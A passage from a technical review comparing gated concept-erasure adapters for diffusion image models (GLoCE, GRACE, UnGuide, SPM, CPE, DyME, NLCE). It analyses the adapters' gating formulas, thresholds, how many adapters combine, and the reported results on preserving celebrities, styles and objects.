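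Adding directions to V doesn't help. With 16 directions instead of one, the program recognized 14.83% of erased celebrities. Lee and colleagues explain that the extra directions also raise the anchors' scores, which raises the centre so much that the gate misses many targets.

The calibration needs little data. One anchor per target preserved other celebrities almost as well as three did (94.00% compared with 95.17%), and generating more than three images per concept made little difference. Erasing one celebrity takes about two minutes on an A6000 graphics card and adds about 100,000 parameters. CPE's module is slightly smaller and trains about as quickly without its adversarial stage, but it needs many more anchors.

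### Erasing one person from a picture of two

If the prompt is "a portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried" and Musk is the target, a whole-prompt gate would apply the adapter to both faces. GLoCE's gate scores the features at each position separately, so it can open over Musk's face alone. Activation maps in the GLoCE paper show this pattern in several layers and at several denoising steps. A change to one face can still influence the other, because the U-Net's attention layers pass information between positions.

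To measure this, Lee and colleagues paired 50 celebrities to be erased with 100 to be kept, using prompts such as "{name} and {name} in an official photo". They generated images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and selected only the prompts and seeds for which the face-recognition program identified both people with a score of at least 0.99. They sampled 600 of these and ran them again with each erasure method. The program had to identify the kept person with a probability of at least 0.9.

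| Method, with 50 celebrities erased | Erased person recognized | Other person recognized |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, cross-attention only | 17.17% | 13.17% |
| ESD, other layers included | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.00% | 20.67% |
| MACE | 9.50% | 81.83% |
| GLoCE | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| GLoCE without its gate | 0.67% | 74.83% |

The unedited model passes all of these prompts by design, so the last column shows how much each method lost. ESD and Unified Concept Editing mostly destroyed the second person along with the first. MACE did much better, but it had an advantage because its training anchors were the same 100 celebrities used in the test. GLoCE beat MACE with three anchors per target. Using all 100 celebrities as anchors raised GLoCE's figure only to 96.00%, so any overlap between its original anchors and the test names can't explain much of its result.

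With the gate, GLoCE preserved the second person in 571 images, about 122 more than without it, but the erased person also appeared in about three more images. It is a little surprising that GLoCE preserved anyone without the gate, given how much information the replacement discards. This is probably because connections in the U-Net carry features around individual layers. The ablation ran with 50 modules installed, so it doesn't show how much the gate matters when an owner erases one person.

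With one celebrity erased at a time, GLoCE kept the other person recognizable in 94.67% to 96.67% of images for the four targets tested, compared with 65.33% to 78.00% for MACE.

In these experiments, GLoCE does better at this task than several methods that change the weights. The comparison includes neither CPE nor SPM, so it doesn't show whether a gate on image positions beats a gate on tokens. CPE might do well too, since its gate treats each name separately. The filtering also favours pictures in which the program can easily find both faces. Pictures in which the model blends two people, or puts one behind the other, would be a harder test.

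GLoCE's lead was smaller for objects. With dogs erased, prompts that paired a dog with another object still produced the other object in 92.37% of cases for GLoCE, 90.68% for ESD and 83.90% for MACE. Dogs still appeared in 5.08% of cases for GLoCE, 14.41% for ESD and 7.63% for MACE.

The group also tested GLoCE on Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer model. With Barack Obama erased, the program identified him in 9.64% of the two-person images and his companion in 75.90%. With Queen Elizabeth erased, the figures were 8.82% and 74.51%. This is far better than ESD, which kept Obama's companions recognizable in only 2.47% of images, but worse than GLoCE's results on the older model. Either the features separate less cleanly in the transformer or the settings need adjusting for it.

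### Steering by projection

Steering methods such as CASteer also edit each position separately, scaling the edit by the feature's positive projection onto a concept direction. If f is a unit vector for the target concept and c is the feature at one position, the new feature is c − β max(f · c, 0) f, where β sets the strength. The clipped projection serves the same purpose as SPM's regulator, except that it can't be negative.

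However, a single direction may be a poor detector. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that at the default threshold this gate fired on 65% of the features from concepts the model should keep and missed 21% of those from the target. Raising the threshold reduced the false activations but caused more misses. Partly removing from f whatever it shared with the concepts to be kept gave better results. With Snoopy as the target, CLIP then classified 10.8% of the images as Snoopy, compared with 35.0% for CASteer, and Mickey's FID fell from 180 to 82. GLoCE subtracts "a celebrity" for a similar purpose, but it uses one general concept where RASteer needs a list.

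### GRACE uses one gate per layer

Gong and colleagues proposed GRACE in September 2026. It averages each layer's features over all positions, so its gate can respond to what is in the picture but not to where it is.

GRACE first runs 500 prompts about the target through the original model and records features in seven cross-attention layers. It then applies principal component analysis to these features, giving more weight to prompts that CLIP rates as closer to the target. It keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, and these form the basis V of the target subspace. For the singer Ariana Grande, that took between 6 and 12 directions per layer, in layers with 640 or 1,280 channels.

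Training then teaches the adapter what to draw instead. GRACE takes the prompt's CLIP vector e_c and subtracts its component along the target's vector e_s:

e_safe ∝ e_c − (e_c · e_s)e_s

The first loss pulls the CLIP vector of the predicted image toward e_safe, so the owner doesn't have to choose a surrogate. The second penalizes the share of the adapter's change that falls outside the target subspace, which limits the direction of the change but not its size. Neither loss trains the adapter to keep its change small on anchor concepts, as CPE's anchoring loss does, so preserving harmless images depends more on the gate.

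If h is the averaged feature vector of a layer, the gate is

E = ‖Vᵀh‖/‖h‖

g = σ(40(E − τ)), with τ = √(K/C) + 0.03

E² is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the target subspace. For a vector with a uniformly random direction, this share averages K/C, where K is the number of dimensions in the subspace and C is the number of channels. The paper therefore uses √(K/C) as the value of E expected from unrelated content, and adds a margin of 0.03.

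That margin is small for a slope of 40. At the reference level, E − τ is −0.03, so the gate is σ(−1.2), or about 0.23. The adapter would then run at almost a quarter of its strength on content that, by the paper's own reference, has nothing to do with the target. The result is the same for any K and C. Take a layer with 8 directions and 1,280 channels, where √(K/C) is 0.079 and τ is 0.109:

| E | Gate |
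|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.079, the reference level | 0.23 |
| 0.109, the threshold | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.97 |

Lowering the gate to 0.01 at the reference level would require a margin of about 0.115, nearly four times the published one. A steep enough slope would also work, but at 80, the steepest slope the group tested, the gate would still be about 0.08.

Real features aren't random vectors, so harmless images may fall well above or below the reference level, and Gong's group acknowledges that the threshold offers no guarantee for them. The gate may also respond to harmless images because the subspace contains whatever varies among pictures of the target, which for a singer could include camera angle and stage lighting, and because GRACE, unlike GLoCE, doesn't subtract a baseline. The group also notes that a small subspace isn't necessarily specific to the target. A plot of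 gate values on ordinary captions would show whether the gate responds to them, but the paper plots E only during training.

A second factor depends on the denoising step. The adapter's output is multiplied by both g and

η(t) = 1/(1 + exp(t − t_start))

where t counts down to zero as the image forms. If t_start is 30 in a 50-step run, the factor is 0.05 at t = 33, 0.5 at t = 30 and 0.95 at t = 27. The adapter thus stays nearly off while the layout forms and switches on over about six steps. The group sets t_start separately for each concept, because an early start erases more thoroughly and a late one does less harm to neighbouring concepts. This factor protects the composition of every picture equally, whether or not the target is in it.

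### How well GRACE preserves other images

In Gong and colleagues' main comparison, on Stable Diffusion v1.5, GRACE erased Snoopy about as well as the strongest competing methods and had the lowest FID for each of the other characters.

| Snoopy erased | Original | GRACE | SPM | SPEED | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, CLIP score (lower means more erased) | 28.32 | 20.07 | 19.38 | 20.90 | 23.50 |
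| Winnie the Pooh, FID | – | 25.23 | 26.63 | 25.97 | 58.41 |
| Hello Kitty, FID | – | 21.07 | 21.99 | 25.71 | 86.81 |
| Pikachu, FID | – | 19.74 | 32.37 | 21.43 | 91.78 |
| Everyday captions, CLIP score | 26.73 | 26.65 | 26.19 | 26.31 | 25.13 |
| Everyday captions, FID | – | 19.32 | 19.53 | 20.45 | 27.71 |

Most of GRACE's leads over SPM and SPEED are narrow. Its widest lead over SPM, for Pikachu, looks doubtful because SPM scored below 20 in tests by SPM's own developers and by Li's group. Those tests used v1.4 and different image sets, but their scores would put SPM level with GRACE.

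The FIDs on everyday captions are hard to interpret. No method scores below 19, although a closed gate would score near zero with matching seeds. In Wu's tests, which did match the seeds, SPM had an FID of only 2.57 after erasing nudity from v1.4. Gong's comparison may have used different seeds for the two sets of images, which would add a large constant to every method's score. If so, the CLIP score is more informative, and it hardly changed for Snoopy.

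GRACE did better on artistic styles. After it erased Van Gogh, images in Picasso's style had an FID of 28.32, compared with 55.39 for SPM and 70.49 for SPEED. Monet's and Rembrandt's styles also changed less than with either other method. With 10 celebrities erased, a detector recognized other celebrities in 88.71% of images, close to the original model's 90.12%. With 50 erased, the rate fell to 83.02%.

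The same design works on other generators if the owner trains new adapters for each. On FLUX.1-schnell, GRACE reduced the share of unsafe images from 30.0% to 12.6%, the lowest of the six methods tested. SPM changed everyday images slightly less, with an FID of 14.51 compared with GRACE's 14.93, but reduced the unsafe share only to 18.3%.

The gate's own contribution comes from an ablation on nudity:

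| Version | Nudity rate | Everyday captions, CLIP score | Everyday captions, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRACE | 0.0% | 25.38 | 19.27 |
| Without the gate | 0.0% | 22.15 | 27.50 |
| Without the subspace loss | 0.0% | 21.30 | 28.30 |
| With ordinary principal component analysis | 0.0% | 22.84 | 25.69 |

The original model scored 26.73 on the captions. Without the gate, GRACE lost 4.58 points, and adding the gate recovered 3.23 of those, about 70%. There was no measurable loss of erasure, but every version scored zero on that test, so it can't detect small differences. The remaining loss of 1.35 points is to be expected from a gate that stays partly open on ordinary captions. The paper calls the layer gate and the timestep factor together "energy-driven dynamic gating", so the ablation may have removed both, in which case some of the benefit could come from the late start alone.

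GRACE does not include a test like the two-person test. Its gate averages over positions, which weakens the signal from a face that fills a small part of the picture, and when the gate opens, it opens at every position. Leaving a second person unchanged would then depend on the adapter, which computes the correction at each position from that position's own features.

### UnGuide compares two models' predictions

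Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, decide how much to use an erasure LoRA by checking how strongly it disagrees with the base model. During generation, both versions predict the noise, and the method combines their predictions:

ε = w · ε_base + (1 − w) · ε_LoRA

This equals ε_base + (1 − w)(ε_LoRA − ε_base), so 1 − w is the gate and the difference between the predictions is the adapter's contribution. Unlike most gates, this one can take values outside the range from 0 to 1.

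| Weight w | Gate 1 − w | When UnGuide uses it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | The prompt seems to request the target |
| 1 | 0 | The prompt seems harmless, in the nudity test |
| 2 | −1 | The prompt seems harmless, in the object tests |

A weight of −1 applies the LoRA's correction at double strength, while a weight of 2 reverses it, moving the image away from the LoRA's version and past the original model's.

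The paper's introduction says this choice is based on the diversity of the LoRA's outputs, but its equations use the average difference between two noise predictions. The base model partly denoises an image for the prompt, and both versions then predict the noise in that same image. The method computes the length of the difference between their predictions, averages it over several random starts, and does the same for an empty prompt. If the prompt's average is higher than the empty prompt's, w is −1. Otherwise, w is 1 or 2. The method therefore uses information from image generation, but makes a single decision for the whole prompt.

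With a LoRA trained to erase cats, 10 denoising steps and 30 repeats, three separate runs gave these average differences:

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of the cat" | 3.72 | 3.96 | 3.66 |
| Empty prompt | 3.36 | 3.18 | 3.22 |
| "a photo of the ship" | 2.34 | 2.14 | 2.40 |

The order is right every time, but the cat is only 11% to 25% above the boundary. With a single repeat, the signal is too noisy to use. One single-repeat run gave 2.85 for the cat, 2.90 for the empty prompt and 3.89 for the ship, so UnGuide would have drawn the cat and corrected the ship. Polowczyk and colleagues recommend at least 10 repeats. Their object tests used 30 repeats of 25 steps each, which took about 69 seconds in their timing table. They point out that a service can finish the half-made images and offer them to the user, which makes the extra time reasonable for someone who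 wants many pictures, but not for someone who wants one.

The group's main test used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the 10 classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of simple categories such as airplane, cat and truck. They erased each class, then used CLIP to classify the new images. On average, CLIP still recognized the erased class in 6.54% of images and its synonyms in 7.67%, compared with 98.63% and 83.64% before erasure. It recognized the other nine classes in 98.65%, within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the figure before erasure. Erasure was weakest for birds, at 16.03%, and dogs, at 12.16%.

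UnGuide's average was slightly better than the one listed for MACE (8.49%, 10.53% and 97.35%), but the MACE figures appear to contain copying errors. Dog and automobile have identical results, as do frog and bird, and horse and cat. The results also omit the most useful comparison, the same LoRA at a fixed strength, so they don't show how much the weighting contributes. Preserving nine distinct classes from prompts like "a photo of the ship" is also an easy test for any gate.

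The nudity experiment is more informative about false activation. UnGuide reduced the number of body parts detected on the I2P prompts from 743 to 31. On 30,000 everyday captions, its CLIP score was 29.61, compared with 31.34 for the original model. In this test w was either 1, which reproduces the original model exactly, or −1, which applies the LoRA at double strength. The whole drop in score must therefore come from captions that the method wrongly treated as requests for nudity. Even if each of those captions lost 10 points, a severe mismatch between caption and image, about one caption in six must have triggered the LoRA.

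## Running many gated adapters at once

A model owner who has to erase one celebrity often has to erase dozens, and each adapter adds a gate that can open by mistake. If each gate falsely opens on 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, then with 50 adapters at least one gate opens on about 39% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 100 adapters, the figure is 63%. Keeping the total at 1% with 50 adapters would require each gate to open falsely on only about one harmless prompt in 5,000.

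Real errors are correlated because the gates use the same text embeddings or image features. A prompt for an actor the model should keep may open several celebrity gates together, while a prompt about soup opens none. Correlation can lower the share of prompts with at least one open gate, but it doesn't change the average number of open gates per prompt, which is 0.5 here. At the extreme, all 50 gates open wrongly on the same 1% of prompts, so each of those prompts gets 50 unwanted corrections and the other 99% are unchanged.

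Gates that stay slightly open cause a similar problem. Suppose 50 adapters would make equally large corrections at full strength, and each adapter's gate has a value of 0.15 on a harmless prompt. The combined correction is 7.5 times the size of one full-strength correction if they all point in the same direction, but only about 1.06 times (0.15 × √50) if they are at right angles to one another. The damage therefore depends heavily on how the system combines its adapters.

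### How the methods combine adapters

The gated methods keep every adapter installed, and the gates determine which ones act. *DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) instead proposes loading only the adapters a prompt needs.

| Method | Which adapters act | Level of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | All, each scaled by its gate | Whole prompt |
| CPE | The one with the highest gate value | Each token |
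| GLoCE | The one with the highest gate value | Each image position in each layer |
| GRACE | All, with less weight on those that overlap | Each layer and denoising step |
| DyME | Only the loaded ones, averaged | Whole image |

SPM simply adds everything up:

y = Wx + Σ_c γ_c(p) (v_reg,c · x) v_sig,c

Here γ_c(p) is the value that Facilitated Transport, SPM's prompt gate, gives to concept c. Adding the corrections suits prompts that combine two targets. In a sample image from Lyu and colleagues, made from a prompt for a comic of Snoopy sailing, the adapters for "comic" and "Snoopy" together remove both the comic style and the dog. But unwanted corrections add up in the same way.

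CPE and GLoCE apply at most one correction to each token or position, which limits the size of a mistake. This doesn't make mistakes rarer, because the highest of 50 gate values is at least as high as the highest of any 10 of them. Adding corrections together would also make little sense for GLoCE. Each of its modules replaces the features X with new ones, so adding the corrections from two fully open modules would produce X′₁ + X′₂ − X, which matches neither replacement.

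Choosing one adapter is a drawback when two targets occupy the same place. In a portrait of an erased celebrity in an erased artist's style, the face shows both concepts, and GLoCE would correct only one of them at each position in a layer. Later layers might correct the other. Lee's group erased celebrities and styles in separate experiments, so the results don't show whether both would be erased.

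GRACE starts from the target subspaces that its gates use. For concepts m and n, with bases V_m and V_n of K_m and K_n directions, Gong and colleagues define the overlap as

O_mn = ‖V_mᵀV_n‖² / min(K_m, K_n)

This is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Each adapter then gets the weight

w_m = 1/(1 + Ō_m)

where Ō_m is the average overlap with the other concepts. The average gives more influence to adapters that are more active at that layer and step.

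An adapter's weight can't fall below one half. That is the right weight for two fully active adapters with identical subspaces, because their halved corrections add up to one full correction. With 50 such adapters, though, the total is 25 full corrections. Gong's group deliberately kept the reduction from growing with the number of concepts, so the rule can at best halve the total correction when adapters overlap.

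The averaging also lets a nearly inactive adapter weaken an active one. Suppose an owner installs adapters for two similar singers, with an overlap of 0.8. A prompt names the first singer, and the second adapter is almost shut, with an activity of 0.01. Because the second is the only other adapter, the average overlap is still about 0.8, and the first adapter drops to 56% of its strength. With more adapters installed, less similar ones would dilute this effect. The group's component ablation covers only nudity, so it doesn't test the rule.

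### SPM with one, two and three characters

Lyu's group erased Snoopy, then added an adapter for Mickey and another for SpongeBob. FID compares the images with those from the original model in every row except the last.

| Measure | Original model | Snoopy erased | Snoopy and Mickey | Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, CLIP error rate (higher means more erased) | 0.62 | 20.12 | 20.62 | 25.75 |
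| Pikachu, FID | – | 18.61 | 26.69 | 33.19 |
| Dog, FID | – | 10.11 | 13.45 | 14.69 |
| Legislator, FID | – | 7.40 | 16.03 | 20.66 |
| Everyday captions, FID against photographs | 13.24 | 13.24 | 13.26 | 13.26 |

The FID for "legislator" nearly tripled, although none of the three characters is related to legislators. This is expected from gates that rarely close completely. Snoopy's error rate also rose as the other adapters were added, presumably because each adapter's gate opens partway for similar characters, though such spillover helps on another target.

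The last row barely changes because two models can have the same FID against a set of photographs while producing quite different images. FID also compares only the mean and covariance of each set, so changes to individual images can cancel out. When ESD erased three characters instead of one, the FID for "legislator" rose from 55.18 to 73.96, while the FID against photographs improved slightly, from 13.68 to 13.46.

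A model's images can drift without the model losing the concept. The CLIP score for "legislator" was 57.64 before erasure and 57.63 with three SPM adapters, so the new images match the word as well as the old ones did. The drift matters much more to an owner who has promised users unchanged pictures than to one who only needs recognizable legislators.

Gong's group found more damage to images generated from everyday captions than Lyu's group did. When they erased Snoopy, Winnie the Pooh and Hello Kitty from Stable Diffusion v1.5, SPM's CLIP score on the captions fell from 26.19 with one character erased to 24.47 with two and 24.07 with three, compared with 26.73 for the original model. The score for GRACE, their own method, fell only from 26.65 to 26.06. Different characters, model versions and settings could explain some of the disagreement with Lyu's flat results, but CLIP score is also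 better suited to detecting damage because it compares each image with its caption. Lyu's group erased up to 20 Disney characters, but published only sample images of the result.

### Fifty celebrities and a hundred styles

The largest tests of gated adapters erase dozens of celebrities and check whether a face-recognition program still identifies the celebrities who were not erased. Lee and colleagues also erased 100 artistic styles with CPE and used the same check for spillover.

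| Method and targets | Erased celebrities recognized, before → after | Other celebrities recognized, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CPE, 50 celebrities | 91.35% → 0.37% | 90.86% → 88.26% |
| CPE, 100 styles | – | 90.86% → 89.80% |
| GLoCE, 50 celebrities | 100% → 1.17% | 100% → 95.17% |
| GRACE, 10 celebrities | 89.84% → 1.46% | 90.12% → 88.71% |
| GRACE, 20 celebrities | 90.37% → 2.16% | 90.12% → 86.94% |
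| GRACE, 50 celebrities | 90.91% → 3.29% | 90.12% → 83.02% |

The GLoCE row isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from Lee and colleagues' two-person test, in which the original model scores 100% by selection. Compared with the original model's score in its own test, GLoCE lost 4.8 points and CPE lost 2.6.

CPE's modules for artistic styles hardly affected other concepts. Erasing 100 styles lowered their CLIP score from 29.63 to 20.67, while the score for 100 other styles went from 28.96 to 28.95. Celebrities remained recognizable in 89.80% of CPE's images, compared with 10.79% of MACE's. MACE's figure was 84.64% when the targets were celebrities and the people tested were among its anchors. CPE had no celebrity anchors in the style experiment, so its result is good evidence that its gates stay nearly shut on concepts of another kind.

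GRACE is the only one of these methods with results for several numbers of targets, and its losses grow almost in proportion to that number. It lost 1.4 points with 10 celebrities erased, 3.2 with 20 and 7.1 with 50, or roughly a seventh of a point per celebrity. Its CLIP score on everyday captions also fell, from 26.73 to 25.78, 24.11 and 22.86 respectively. CPE's score on such captions, which is on a different scale, fell from 31.34 to 31.29 with 50 celebrities erased.

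GRACE's gate and its combination rule could together explain much of this. Each gate has a value of about 0.23 when its input is at the level GRACE's designers expect from unrelated content. Fifty such gates add up to 11.5, and the overlap weights can reduce that to no less than 5.75. A harmless picture could therefore get the equivalent of several full-strength adapters, at least in the later denoising steps.

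GLoCE shows no such build-up. Its 95.17% with 50 celebrities erased is within the range it reached with one, so the other 49 modules seem to have done almost no harm. This fits the idea that selecting the adapter with the highest gate scales better than adding the adapters together, but GLoCE's gates are also much steeper than GRACE's, which could also explain the result. Running the same adapters under both rules would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this.

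Several adapters can also work on one broad target. Lee's group trained separate CPE modules for "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" to erase explicit content. In images generated from the I2P prompts, a detector counted 743 exposed body parts with the original model, 65 with the "nudity" module alone and 40 with all four. The CLIP score on everyday captions was 31.30 with one module and 31.19 with four, a small drop for an owner who worries mainly about leakage.

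### DyME and the choice of adapters

For DyME, which has no gate, Liu and colleagues train one LoRA per concept and store them all. To generate an image, the system loads the LoRAs for the concepts it has to suppress, makes a separate noise prediction with each, and averages the predictions. If it loads none, the original model runs unchanged.

The result depends on who picks the adapters. Liu's group writes in one place that DyME identifies the right subset for each prompt, and in another that the user specifies it. They don't describe a program that makes the choice. Their test prompts follow the pattern "a photo of the {target concepts}", which they say makes the subset "explicit and easy to identify".

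The tests assume that the correct adapters are chosen for each prompt. In every results table, DyME's accuracy on concepts it should preserve matches the original model's to two decimal places. This is expected only if no adapter was active on those prompts, and the group confirms that DyME loads none for them. The preservation figures therefore describe unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4. A real selector would make mistakes, and a prompt naming both a target and a permitted concept would load an adapter that might alter both. A whole-prompt gate with a cutoff, like the one in *Semantic Surgery*, could choose the adapters, but its errors would then worsen the system's results.

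The erasure results are more informative because the adapters run in those tests. One test used prompts that each named a single animal from CIFAR-100, a standard set of 100 everyday categories. CLIP still recognized beavers in 1% of images, otters in 0.5%, seals in 6%, dolphins in 13% and whales in 22%. These figures are the same whether the collection holds 5 adapters or 20, since the other adapters never load.

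In the same test, SPM's average leakage for the five animals rose from 14.7% with 5 concepts erased to 47.6% with 20, while its accuracy on other concepts stayed between 85% and 90%. The rise is surprising because extra adapters made the erasure of Snoopy slightly stronger in Lyu's experiment. Adding adapters could weaken an erasure if the new corrections happen to oppose the old ones, but that doesn't easily explain why leakage tripled. Liu's group may have trained SPM differently for long lists of concepts, but they report only that they used its default configuration.

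Prompts that name several targets test how well DyME's adapters work together. An image counts as a failure if CLIP recognizes even one target.

| Targets named in the prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SPM | 32.5% | 36.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| DyME without orthogonality training | 40.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| DyME | 2.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

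The improvement comes from training the adapters to act in different directions. One loss penalizes pairs of adapters whose changes to a cross-attention layer's output have a high cosine similarity. (As written, this loss is even lower for opposite changes than for perpendicular ones.) A second loss works on the weights, so it doesn't depend on the training prompts. If M_i is adapter i's combined change to the value and output matrices, this loss pushes M_iᵀM_j + M_jᵀM_i toward zero. With two targets, the first loss alone cut failures from 40.0% to 8.5%, the second alone to 34.5%, and the two together to 2.0%.

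Liu's group offers a proof that the two changes are perpendicular for every input when the second loss is zero. The proof works only if both adapters receive the same image features. In deeper layers they generally don't, because each adapter has already altered the features in its own run. The stricter condition M_iᵀM_j = 0 would cover that case, but it limits how many adapters a layer can hold. Each adapter can affect up to 16 directions of a layer's output, so a layer with 640 channels has room for only 40 adapters that use all 16 without overlapping.

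Erasing many targets at once remains difficult. The group built a benchmark of 300 characters, sorted into 73 series and 27 brands, and tried to erase whole brands at once. For the third of brands with the most characters, CLIP still found at least one character in 51.0% of images, down from 92.0% with the original model. For the third with the fewest characters, the rate was 6.5%. The test gets harder as the list grows, since detecting any one character counts as a failure. Averaging across adapters probably adds to the difficulty, because with 62 adapters loaded, the most in the benchmark, each supplies less than 2% of the final prediction.

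### Storage and running cost per concept

The published measurements of resource use come from different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The sizes in megabytes for SPM, CPE and GLoCE assume four bytes per parameter.

| Method | Size per concept | Training per concept | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 430,000 parameters, 1.7 MB | 1.2 hours (A100) | 0.15 seconds |
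| CPE | 75,000 parameters, 0.3 MB | 7 minutes (A6000) | No figure |
| GLoCE | 100,000 parameters, 0.4 MB | 2 minutes (A6000) | "Negligible", no timing |
| GRACE | 29.7 MB | About 11 minutes | No figure |
| DyME | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Most of these methods need very little storage. Fifty CPE modules take up about 15 MB and fifty GLoCE modules about 20 MB. Fifty GRACE adapters would need about 1.5 GB, over 40% of the size of Stable Diffusion's U-Net at four bytes per parameter. That may be acceptable on a server, but it is a lot for a safety add-on that users have to download.

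Running time is a bigger concern for SPM. In Lyu's timings, an image takes 3 seconds without adapters and 6 seconds with 20. At the same rate, it would take 10.5 seconds with 50. Most of the added time goes to adapters that should have no effect on the image. A cutoff on Facilitated Transport's values could let the system skip these adapters for the whole image, which would save time and reduce drift. GLoCE can't skip its gates this way because they have to check the features at every step.

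The amount of computation DyME needs depends on the prompt. A harmless prompt needs no extra computation if the selector is right, but each loaded adapter needs its own noise prediction, so a prompt with five targets takes roughly five times as much computation per step. Adding a concept later could also require more training than with the other methods. An SPM, CPE or GLoCE module can join a collection without any change to the existing ones, whereas DyME trains its adapters together to keep them distinct. Liu's group doesn't test whether a new adapter can work with the others without retraining them.

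## When the gate opens on harmless prompts

### Choosing the threshold

Raising a gate's threshold keeps it shut on more harmless prompts, but also on more requests for the target concept. The best threshold depends partly on how often users request the target. Suppose they do so in one prompt out of 1,000, and the gate opens on 99% of those prompts and 1% of the others. The gate is then correct on 99% of prompts, but it opens on about ten harmless prompts for every request for the target.

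Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off for GLoCE with 50 celebrities erased. They repeated their 600-image test of celebrity pairs at several tolerances, which set how far the threshold lies above the scores of similar celebrities. A false activation in this test means the gate opens over the second person's face.

| Tolerance | Second person recognized (higher is better) | Erased person recognized (lower is better) |
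|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.17% | 1.67% |
| 1.0 | 85.83% | 1.67% |
| 2.5 (default) | 95.17% | 1.17% |
| 5.0 | 97.83% | 6.50% |

Raising the setting from 0.5 to 2.5 improved both results. The face-recognition program identified the second person in 90 more images and the erased person in three fewer, so an owner has no reason to choose the lower settings. At 0.5, the gate preserved only about five points more than no gate. Raising the setting from 2.5 to 5.0 made the second person recognizable in 16 more images, but also the erased person in 32 more. The group published no results between 2.5 and 5.0, so a better compromise may lie there.

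A higher threshold can't by itself make a gate catch more targets, so the slight improvement in erasure must have another cause. A difference of three images could easily be chance. Or, at a low tolerance, several of the 50 gates may open over the same face, and the module selected may belong to a different celebrity and correct the face less well. The tolerance also affects the gate's slope, which is ten times as steep at 0.5 as at 5.0, so the experiment changed both the threshold and the slope.

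To preserve more than the default does, an owner could weaken the replacement features instead of raising the tolerance. When Lee's group halved the features' strength and left the tolerance at 2.5, the second person was recognizable in 98.17% of images and the erased person in 4.83%. Both figures are slightly better than at a tolerance of 5.0.

For nudity, the group lowered the tolerance to 1.5 and made the replacement five times as strong. A detector then found 8 exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts, down from 743. But the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.34 to 30.95. With 50 celebrities erased, it was 31.33. The lower tolerance probably opened the gates on more harmless captions, and the stronger replacement would have made each mistake more visible.

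### Names that share a word

A harmless prompt can open a gate by sharing a word with the target's name. Facilitated Transport, SPM's prompt gate, is especially prone to this because its value is at least the fraction of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt.

Lyu and colleagues test shared words only with the mouse and Batman examples, which are sample images without measurements. From these, they conclude that distance in CLIP's embedding space is a more accurate guide to similarity than shared tokens.

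That conclusion fits poorly with the gate's design, in which a high token share overrides a low cosine. The test also does little to check the token rule. If CLIP's tokenizer treats "Batman" as a single token, as it does many common names, then the other names share letters with it but no tokens. The mouse example tests the rule only if the gate was given "Mickey Mouse" rather than "Mickey", and it is unclear from the appendix which name was used.

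Erasing one of two celebrities who share a first name would be a harder test. The closest evidence comes from CPE, where people who shared a first name with an erased celebrity rarely became unrecognizable. But CPE's gate learns from context which tokens matter, so this result is weak evidence about a gate that counts matching tokens.

### Flowers, dogs and other close neighbours

Some concepts resemble the target so closely that their features overlap, whatever their names are. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, published in March 2026, reports that localized methods such as GLoCE weaken these neighbouring concepts, and proposes an alternative, NLCE.

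The NLCE group tested 34 kinds of flower and 94 dog breeds on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with five prompt templates and five seeds for each. They erased one flower or breed at a time, then checked all the others with classifiers that are 99% accurate for flowers and 97.3% for dogs.

| Erased concept | GLoCE, target still recognized | GLoCE, others recognized | NLCE, target still recognized | NLCE, others recognized |
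|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 32% | 78.91% | 0% | 82.06% |
| Camellia | 92% | 78.55% | 12% | 84.24% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 84% | 74.49% | 16% | 79.13% |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 28% | 73.59% | 0% | 75.91% |

GLoCE lost between a fifth and just over a quarter of its images of other flowers and breeds. It still preserved more of them than the eight other existing methods in three of the four tests, but this was partly because it erased little. When camellia was the target, 23 of the 25 camellia images were still recognizable.

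Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this. Lowering it might remove more Chesapeake Bay retrievers, but it would also alter more of the other breeds, a quarter of which GLoCE had already lost. The gate's single direction may not separate one breed from the rest, or GLoCE may have been poorly calibrated. It needs a suitable baseline and anchor concepts, and the NLCE group ran the competing methods with their standard settings, which may not suit flowers.

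The losses may also overstate the visible damage. The unedited model scores 100% in this test, presumably because of how the group selected or labelled its images. Any change to an image can then only lower the score, and a small change may make the classifier choose a similar breed instead.

GLoCE does much better with celebrities. After it erased 50 of them, the face-recognition program identified other celebrities in 88.38% of images from prompts that named one person, compared with 90.86% for the original model. This drop of 2.5 points is much smaller than the 26-point drop after erasing one dog breed. Lee's group developed GLoCE largely on celebrities, so its settings may suit faces better.

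The NLCE paper also reports SPM's results on the two-person test, which Lee's group hadn't run. GLoCE's gate, which scores image positions, did clearly better than SPM's, which scores the whole prompt. With one celebrity erased at a time, the second person stayed recognizable in about 95% of images with GLoCE, compared with 43.33% to 72.67% with SPM.

### How NLCE protects neighbours

NLCE needs no training. It first looks through a large list of concepts, such as Wikipedia titles, for names close to the target's. It drops abstract and obscure ones, then ranks the rest by how much their images resemble the target's. If P_F projects onto the target's main directions and P_N onto the neighbours', the method multiplies the key and value matrices in cross-attention by

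(I − βP_F) + γP_N P_F

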